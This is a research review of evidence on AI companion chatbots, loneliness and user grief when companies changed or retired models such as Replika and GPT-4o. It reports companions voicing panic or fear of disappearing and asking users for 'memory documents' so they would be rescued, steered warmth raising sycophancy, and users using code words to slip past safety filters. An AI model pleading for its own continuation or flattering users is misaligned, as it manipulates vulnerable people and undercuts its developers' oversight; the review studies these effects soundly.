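Nobody can know what those 30 students would have done without the app. Some might have phoned a friend or a helpline, and others might have had nobody to call. A survey of current users can't include anyone who died, or many who left because the app made them feel worse. Still, 3% is a substantial share for an outcome this serious. Lower average wellbeing among companionship users doesn't contradict these students' accounts, since an app could save a few people's lives and do little for most others.

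Many of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' first survey also described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods. Some, including some who reported these benefits, described using the app too much, becoming dependent on it or withdrawing from other people.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit before and after they began using the app, and added interviews. The Reddit comparison doesn't rely on people's memories of how they used to feel. After starting Replika, users expressed more emotion in their posts, but also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the effects depended heavily on context. Users might also have written more about loneliness because the app had made them used to discussing it.

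In *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues started with nearly 250,000 Reddit posts and extracted 8,207 accounts of people interacting with companions. These accounts described 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms. The posts are not a representative sample of users' experiences, especially since the researchers used only popular posts from the Character.AI community, where dramatic stories probably attract more votes than accounts of ordinary chats.

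People who posted about chatbots as romantic partners more often described strong attachment and using the chatbot to regulate their mood. Those who posted about chatbots as coaches more often described disruption to their daily lives and offline relationships. Perhaps people who use a coach write more about their goals, and so also about failing to reach them. Even so, a rule that covered only romantic chatbots would miss the disruption reported with coaches.

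Relying on a chatbot also doesn't always lead to visible harm. After excluding storytelling, Nguyen and colleagues checked 114 conversations for signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or deferring to the chatbot's judgement. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations, but evidence of harm in only 10.5%. They could easily have missed harm outside the chat, since a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

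### Different kinds of users

Averages can also hide groups of users who fare differently. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who had longer sessions with companion chatbots were slightly lonelier, but session length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness. Frequency of use had no clear link with loneliness. The study sorted users into seven groups, including "well-adjusted moderate" users, "lonely light" users and "fulfilled dependent" users. As the last group shows, someone can rely heavily on a chatbot and be fairly content.

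Sahandi and Banks grouped their 467 participants by how they related to their AI companion. They used five measures, including how useful the companion was, how close people felt to it and how far they thought it could have feelings. They formed the groups with latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding people with similar combinations of answers. The table lists the five groups from most to least bonded, with average scores out of 7.

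| Group | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | Belief that it can feel | Sense of connection and care | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |

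Even the most bonded group was undecided about whether the AI could feel anything, which fits earlier evidence that people can form a bond without fully believing that the machine has feelings. The users who felt closest to their companion also gave it the highest ratings for usefulness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that usefulness and intimacy grow together, which may help explain how a bond can develop from help with a job application.

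Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in how connected and cared for the AI made people feel, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. A companion may therefore make someone feel cared for during a conversation without doing much to reduce their loneliness.

Sahandi and Banks found that the most bonded users were the least lonely, while Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots for companionship. These findings seem to conflict, but the bonded group had only about 30 people and was clearly less lonely than only two of the other four groups. The studies also made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared people who came for companionship with people who came for other reasons, while everyone in Sahandi and Banks's sample already talked to AI socially. Lonely people may be more likely to seek a companion, and those who then form a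 close bond may be the ones it helped.

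## Randomised trials of companion chatbots

Folk and Dunn's panel study could not rule out that some other difficulty had made people both lonelier and more interested in chatbots. Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign who talks to the chatbot. People in these trials usually feel less lonely right after talking to a warm chatbot. There is much less evidence that weeks of such conversations help.

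### Relief after one conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a claim they had heard from Replika's chief executive and investors, that lonely people use the app and feel less lonely because of it. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who chatted with the chatbot and 7.1 among those who chatted with another person, and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. Neither drop was large, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

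Loneliness also fell by 3.1 points among the YouTube viewers, which was not statistically significant. But only 37 people watched videos and 54 knowingly talked to the chatbot, so the experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot reduces loneliness more than a favourite video does. The researchers told another group that the same chatbot was a person. Only 37% believed it, and their loneliness fell by 9.9 points. They had started out lonelier, though, and the group was no longer randomised once the researchers excluded those who didn't believe it.

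In a longer experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes on each of seven days, while 362 others only reported their loneliness once a day. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a chat, and afterwards it was about 5.5 points lower than in the other group. Most of the benefit seems to have gone by the next day. The chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their chats, no better than the 33 to 37 the other group averaged on days two, three and five. De Freitas has since described the relief as acute rather than durable, because it did not build up from one session to the next.

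Both groups became less lonely over the week, perhaps because the daily questions felt like somebody checking in. Without a comparison group, this change could easily have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The companion had instructions to be caring and friendly. The assistant could help with many topics but had to stay formal and impersonal. The most limited chatbot handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

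| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Felt heard (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| Assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Limited chatbot | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

Unlike Replika and ChatGPT users, these participants did not choose their chatbot, and the chatbots used the same model, so the companion's advantage must come from how the researchers set it up. A company can apparently make people feel less lonely for a while by changing a model's instructions, without making the model more capable. However, the assistant was probably colder than the real ChatGPT, so commercial companions may have a smaller advantage over commercial assistants.

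Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than participants' views of how well the chatbot performed. Participants answered the same questions about loneliness twice, so they might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In a further experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat and still found the effect.

### Weeks of daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss any topic they liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as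 how historical events shaped technology).

Average loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and people also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can only compare different ways of using it. Holidays or the time of year could therefore explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The differences between groups were small. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People talked longest with the engaging voice, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, yet they were the least dependent. This counts against the idea that the chatbot people use longest also makes them most dependent. But Fang and colleagues adjusted the result for time spent, which the voice itself had increased, so it is not a pure comparison between randomised groups. Personal prompts,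 the closest of the three conversation types to companion use, left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than free conversation did.

In a randomised trial, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjustment for their starting levels. This finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day.

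In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, there was no detectable difference between the groups in loneliness, social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

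With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The relief De Freitas and colleagues measured right after a chat was smaller than that. The trial's result therefore makes a large benefit or harm from three weeks of Replika unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three. Among the Replika users, those who had most wanted company at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more thought it had helped their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano propose that anthropomorphism is how a chatbot comes to affect people's social lives, but two of their other results make this doubtful. People who anthropomorphised Replika did not score differently on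 the social health scale. Some participants also anthropomorphised the word games, and those who did so more tended to think the games had a greater effect on their relationships. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect people who give high ratings to everything.

#### A chatbot against a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), worked with Folk, Dunn and others on a trial that set a chatbot against a harder comparison, texting another person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for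 Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but didn't reduce their loneliness more over the two weeks.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of empathy in its messages can't explain the result. Students, however, expressed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving it makes them feel that they matter.

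That explanation is hard to reconcile with De Freitas's argument that companions make people want to give care. Perhaps each is right about a different kind of product. The researchers designed Sam to look after the student, whereas a commercial companion may say that it is lonely. A trial could test this by giving some students a version of Sam that describes troubles of its own, although a company might misuse the result.

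The human partners also had practical advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the pairs met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and Dunn says that companion chatbots might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults.

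### Making the same chatbot warmer or colder

The companion and the assistant in De Freitas's experiment differed in several ways at once. Hannah Rose Kirk and a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute instead changed one model's behaviour in measured steps, in a trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

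#### How a steering vector works

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The numbers in the middle layers affect broad features of the reply, such as its tone. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the software adds at one of these layers:

new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

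The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. Suppose the original numbers are (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and the vector is (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). With λ at 0.5, the new numbers are (0.4, −0.95, 0.4). With λ at −0.5, they are (0, −1.05, 0.6), which is a move of the same size in the opposite direction. With λ at 0, the numbers stay the same. A real model's lists contain thousands of numbers.

To find the vector, Kirk's team collected nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies contained features such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. An algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it made these replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The team applied the vector to Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone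 can download and modify.

Writing "be warm" in the chatbot's instructions would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked chatbots to change their manner, scores for relationship-seeking shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale for chatbots with written personas, and by less than a quarter of a point for those with strong steering.

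The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Llama's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were slightly outside the range used in the trial. Participants who grew attached to a warmer chatbot may therefore have been responding partly to how much it agreed with them.

#### Liking and wanting

In the trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to one of five strengths, from −1 to 1. The trial also randomised whether they talked about their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

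Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing after the game has stopped being fun. Kirk's team measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by how sad they were each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

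The table compares people who had a warm chatbot (λ above 0) with those who had a cold one (λ below 0). The figures are points on a 100-point scale, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Warm chatbot compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful | no clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
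| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The warm chatbot's lead in engagement over the cold one shrank by almost two-thirds, as engagement fell slightly with the warm chatbot and rose with the cold one. Sadness at the end of the week grew in every group, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk's team interpret this as people continuing to want the chatbot while liking it less.

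People found the moderately warm chatbot (λ = 0.5) the most engaging, and it produced the strongest attachment and desire for future AI companionship. People liked the full-strength chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk's team suggest that claims of human experience may put people off when they go beyond what people expect from a machine. A company that wanted attached users would therefore have no reason to make its companion as warm as possible.

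The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and they may have been reacting to the end of a month-long routine. At the end, participants were also offered the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but people with a warm chatbot were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with a cold one. Laura's friendliness did affect how people said goodbye, but saying goodbye to Laura took only one click.

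Participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it and little effect on most other outcomes. This is surprising if remembered details are an important cue for attachment, because removing them should have weakened the bond. Perhaps a month of short chats contains too little worth remembering, or perhaps warmth makes people feel known. Even without memory, participants thought the warm chatbot was more tailored to them than the cold one.

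#### No gain in health

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect faded over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and contact with friends and family). The trial was large enough that a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than Guingrich and Graziano's small trial provides.

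The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it does not rule out that both helped a little. People who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had only one session, but those who discussed their feelings did not. Kirk's team suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something better. However, the team did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study, so this comparison is weaker than the rest.

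A month of using a warm chatbot also raised participants' ratings of consciousness in AI systems generally by about five points out of 100, although most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. A single session had no such effect a month later.

#### One person in 23

Kirk's team also found that liking and wanting the chatbot both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% came to like it more and want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the team regard as a possible sign of dependency.

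They expressed the effect of warmth on this last group as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. The number was 23 for a warm chatbot compared with a cold one, so if 100 people got the warm chatbot and 100 similar people got the cold one, about four more in the warm group would show the pattern. For people who discussed their feelings with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, the number was 11, or about nine more in every 100.

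"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The main analysis counted only the direction of each person's change, so it would include someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. The team did not show that these people neglected friends or work, and average health did not worsen. The team also used the more lenient one-tailed tests, as Bickmore and Picard had with Laura. The figures are best read as an early warning about a pattern that could matter more over years of use.

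#### Models have become more relationship-seeking

Kirk's team also gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama steered at λ = 0.28, more than half the strength that produced the most attachment.

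These were mostly general models and not companion apps, so relationship-seeking behaviour has been spreading to products that companies sell for other purposes. One automated judge scored single replies, and the trend data end in 2025. Kirk's team point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in short interactions, when warmth is most appealing. Training for engagement might produce the same change, and this analysis can't show which explanation is right.

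### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Most trials give people a chatbot, but in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people stop using AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to do so for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of popular assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

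People who went without AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the other participants. Two weeks after the trial, when they were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general wellbeing did not clearly improve, and they spent about as much time working as before.

Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked AI. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an assistant can displace human contact just by being useful. This is better evidence of displacement than the Character.AI panel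 because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI, but it concerns a different kind of use.

The effect is small and might not appear in another trial. Zhao and colleagues chose their planned sample size to detect an effect three times as large. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could distort the comparison, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Participants also knew that they had given up AI, and some may have made an extra effort to see people. Asked how their social interactions had changed, 42% of the two-week group reported little or no change and about the same share reported an improvement.

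If the finding holds up, it complicates the case against companion apps. Heavy chatbot users might be lonely partly because they ask a chatbot questions they used to ask other people, and a company could cause that without offering any kind of relationship.

### Why the results differ

The trials measured different things at different times, and several of their apparent contradictions disappear once that is taken into account.

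| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 who finished | 7 days | Reporting loneliness only | 5.5 points out of 100 lower right after a chat |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Very small differences |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 who finished | 21 days | Word games | No detectable difference |
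| Li's team | 296 | 14 days | Another student, or a journal | Chatbot no better than journal; student better |
| Kirk's team | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | No detectable difference in social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days without AI | 1 day without AI | 0.10 standard deviations lower without AI |

De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately after a conversation, while the other teams mostly measured it over a longer period. A pleasant activity such as a hot bath would probably reduce loneliness by the first measure but not by the second. A single trial can produce both results, as Li's did when students had better moods after talking to Sam but were no less lonely after two weeks.

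The choice of comparison matters just as much. Using a chatbot does better than sitting alone for 15 minutes, about as well as writing one-sentence journal entries over two weeks, and worse than contact with a new acquaintance. The fair comparison depends on what a lonely person would otherwise do. A student in a hall of residence might knock on a neighbour's door, while a housebound widower may only be able to watch television.

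The effect may also depend on the chatbot's purpose. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without the app. The comparison group got nothing, so part of the benefit may have come from users expecting the app to help. Still, a chatbot that directs people toward others could have a more lasting effect than one that is just pleasant to talk to.

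### Assigned chats and chosen companions

Most people in these trials had not sought out a companion. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, whereas Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day, according to the company. A person who has chosen a character, named it and confided in it for three years may get much more comfort from it than a trial participant does, and may also be at much greater risk.

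The trials also paid people to take part. Kirk's participants earned £12 an hour, and Guingrich and Graziano paid a bonus of up to $10 a week for regular use. Payment keeps people in a trial, but it makes it hard to tell whether they would have come back without it. After Li's trial ended, few students kept talking to Sam. Everyone in Zhao and colleagues' trial had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who could not bear to.

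Replika was the only commercial companion app in these trials, and participants did not have to pay for it. The other teams used ChatGPT or built their own chatbots, none of which had in-app currency, relationship levels or characters that respond to an expiring subscription. The trials therefore provide some evidence about warm conversation but very little about the products that companies build around it.

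None of the trials randomised the business model. Researchers could do so by giving two teams of developers the same companion and letting each team adjust it for six months. One team would earn a fixed fee, and the other would earn more the longer people stayed. If the incentive matters, the two companions should diverge, and so should the wellbeing of the people randomly assigned to them.

A cheaper option would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' trial with people who already pay for a companion chatbot. Researchers could ask each subscriber how much money they would need to give it up for two weeks, then randomly choose who does so. Subscribers who would not give it up for any sum could not take part, but counting them would help researchers roughly estimate how many users the existing trials have missed.

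## What happened when companies changed or withdrew a companion

A company can change or remove a companion for every user on the same day, including people who would never have volunteered for a trial that required giving up a chatbot. Researchers treat these changes as natural experiments and compare what users wrote before and after the date of the change. These studies usually have no control group, so other events in the same weeks can affect the results.

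### Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

The main study of this kind is *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions*, which Julian De Freitas and three colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They compared Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025.

After Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika removed the feature for adults in other countries as well (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Some users took their companion's sudden refusals as rejection by a lover. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

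On 7 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance and presented it as progress. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

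De Freitas's team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post's tone and main emotion, and noted whether it mentioned loss or mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Roughly 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts about losing an attachment mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Boles notes that these are signs in people's language, not clinical assessments.

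The larger shift among Replika users fits the idea that people form closer bonds with a product sold for intimacy. But Replika also removed a paid feature without warning, while OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a more capable model. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, so many users who missed it could use it again for most of the 30 days after the update. Any of these differences could have made the ChatGPT forum calmer.

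Lee and colleagues found a slower change in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, most of which ran on ChatGPT. The average tone of posts and comments had been growing gradually more positive before GPT-5 came out. It changed little at first, then grew gradually more negative. Members also shared far fewer creative prompts and pictures. The initial change may have looked small because the average included comforting replies to upset members. One person surveyed, however, was glad that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

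### Mourning or disappointment

People who post upset messages on forums may be grieving a loved one or complaining that a favourite product has got worse. To distinguish the two, De Freitas's team asked Replika users how disappointed they would be to lose their companion and how much they would mourn it. The users answered the same questions about a pet and about their favourite apps, brands, game characters, voice assistants and cars.

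According to De Freitas, users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the companion than at losing the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than anything except a pet. This is better evidence of a bond than a high score on either question alone, because someone who valued Replika only as a product would have little reason to choose mourning over disappointment. But the users were predicting their feelings, which people often do badly. The wording may also have affected their answers, since "mourning" is an odd word to use about a car but a natural one for somebody who calls a chatbot his wife.

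Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone outside their family and rated it as more supportive than a close friend. The surveys covered active users, so they left out people who had tried the app and felt nothing. The forum posts provide some support of a different kind. On both forums, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to express poor mental health and to want its earlier version back.

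De Freitas reports that in the study's experiments, updates triggered separation distress, not just disappointment, when they disrupted the user's sense that the companion was still the same individual. If an update made a companion slower to reply, for example, the user would get worse service from the same character. But if an update made the companion drop its private jokes and address the user like a bank's help desk, it would seem like a stranger with the same name. This would explain how people could mourn a companion that still had its avatar and stored memories, and why greater capability did not make up for the loss.

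### What the companies gave back

Replika restored the earlier version only for people who had signed up before February 2023, so it could appease customers who were already attached to their companions without promising new customers the same relationship.

OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o faster. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's promise to bring the model back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it." By 12 August it was available to all paying users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. Free users who had grown attached to GPT-4o now had to pay to get it back, so their attachment gave them a reason to subscribe, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

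Users who chose the restored model did not always get replies from it. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu also notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Some of what the protesters missed in GPT-4o may have been behaviour that the company considered a fault.

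On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users got 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". The Guardian reported that many users were in mourning as the date approached, and that some saw the choice of the day before Valentine's Day as mockery. Business customers could keep using the model in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

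The 0.1% figure shows that most people had moved on from GPT-4o, but it is a poor measure of how many were attached to it. It still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and some may have stopped using it once their most personal conversations began going to another model.

#### The Keep4o campaign

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the #keep4o protest on X, written over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. People who complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to write about rights and consent (28% against 15%), but they were not clearly more likely to write about grief or friendship. Lai concludes that the forced switch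 turned private complaints into a collective protest. The posts are consistent with this, but they can't establish what caused the protest.

Wu followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Nearly 23,000 posts included a reason for keeping the model, and each was counted under one or two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
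|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its reliability, so small differences between the rows mean little. Users asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only about 1% of the posts that contained a demand. In far more, they asked OpenAI to explain itself or restore access.

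Supporters were still campaigning to save GPT-4o eight months after OpenAI withdrew it. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* described one supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power could run it. The supporter did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the request to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe.

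*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who found users' campaigns to keep a model worrying in themselves. If a model responds very well to people's emotions, its users may fight to keep it even when its maker has good reason to withdraw it.

### Closures and bans

Soulmate, a companion app, shut down in 2023, a few months after Replika's update. Some users held digital funerals. In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), the communication researcher Jaime Banks found that people described the closure in all three ways. According to Lai's summary of the study, their response depended on what they thought the companion was. People who saw it as a portable persona could try to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in that app mourned its permanent death.

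*"Death" of a Chatbot* reached a similar conclusion from a close reading of about 800 posts in five Reddit communities. People who gave their chatbot a personal name and described it in the language of human relationships tended to express the most intense grief. People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to fix it, while people who thought it was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. But the most distressed users may also be the least willing to accept that a companion has gone, so false hope is not necessarily what keeps them distressed.

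Users who chose to end the relationship tended to feel more closure, though not always. One married father uninstalled an app because he was constantly thinking about its fictional world, in which he was a prince with a female knight to protect him. He wrote that he felt empty afterwards, although he knew the knight was "just lines of code".

There is little research on how teenagers responded when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. *"Death" of a Chatbot* quotes one reaction, "absolute hell", but calls the ban much needed. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. They found that knowing a companion was artificial did not protect people from grief, guilt or a sense of obligation. Users also described disruption from platform changes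 and interruptions. The study does not isolate the effect of the ban, and a few anguished posts cannot show how a typical teenager felt about it.

In China, at least two major platforms removed user-created companions on 15 July 2026, when new national rules on humanlike AI took effect, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026). Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, was discussing dinner with her AI lover, Ai Rui, when a notice appeared saying that the character had been deleted and could not receive messages. A month later, she was still reading their old chats at night until she fell asleep. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void".

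### Trying to bring a companion back

If the service still exists, people often first try to restore the character through conversation. Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed used "anchor words", which were phrases or shared references they repeated after an update to bring back the chatbot's familiar manner. Some used code words, such as "glow" for "love", to avoid triggering safety filters. Others added a note to the chatbot's instructions saying they knew the relationship was a simulation.

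When a company changes or withdraws a companion, users may move it to another chatbot, such as Claude, Gemini or Grok, by copying over its instructions, a description of its personality and a record of the relationship. Some Chinese users exported chat histories of more than a million characters and loaded them into programs on their own computers. If such a program runs a model stored on the same computer, a company's next update won't affect the companion.

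Sometimes the companion produces text that encourages the move. Lee and colleagues' participants described chatbot messages that expressed panic or a fear of disappearing, or that requested "memory documents". Such messages appeal to the urge to give care, and can motivate somebody to rescue a character from the company that runs it. The model may produce them simply because it is continuing a love story in which one partner is about to die.

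Copying a companion's text to another model does not reproduce the original model, so the character will joke, hesitate or flatter differently. A participant in Lee and colleagues' study said a companion moved to Grok still said the same things but was "maybe a little less poetic". One user in Lai's sample of posts wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," rejecting the idea that the companion could be copied.

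People who rebuilt a GPT-4o companion after the model left ChatGPT may have ended up with an earlier version than the one they remembered. Software developers could still use several versions of GPT-4o through a separate paid service that connects other programs to OpenAI's models. But Wu points out that the newest fixed version there dates from November 2024, and OpenAI continued to update the ChatGPT version after that. The paid service also offered a version that tracked those updates, but OpenAI withdrew it four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

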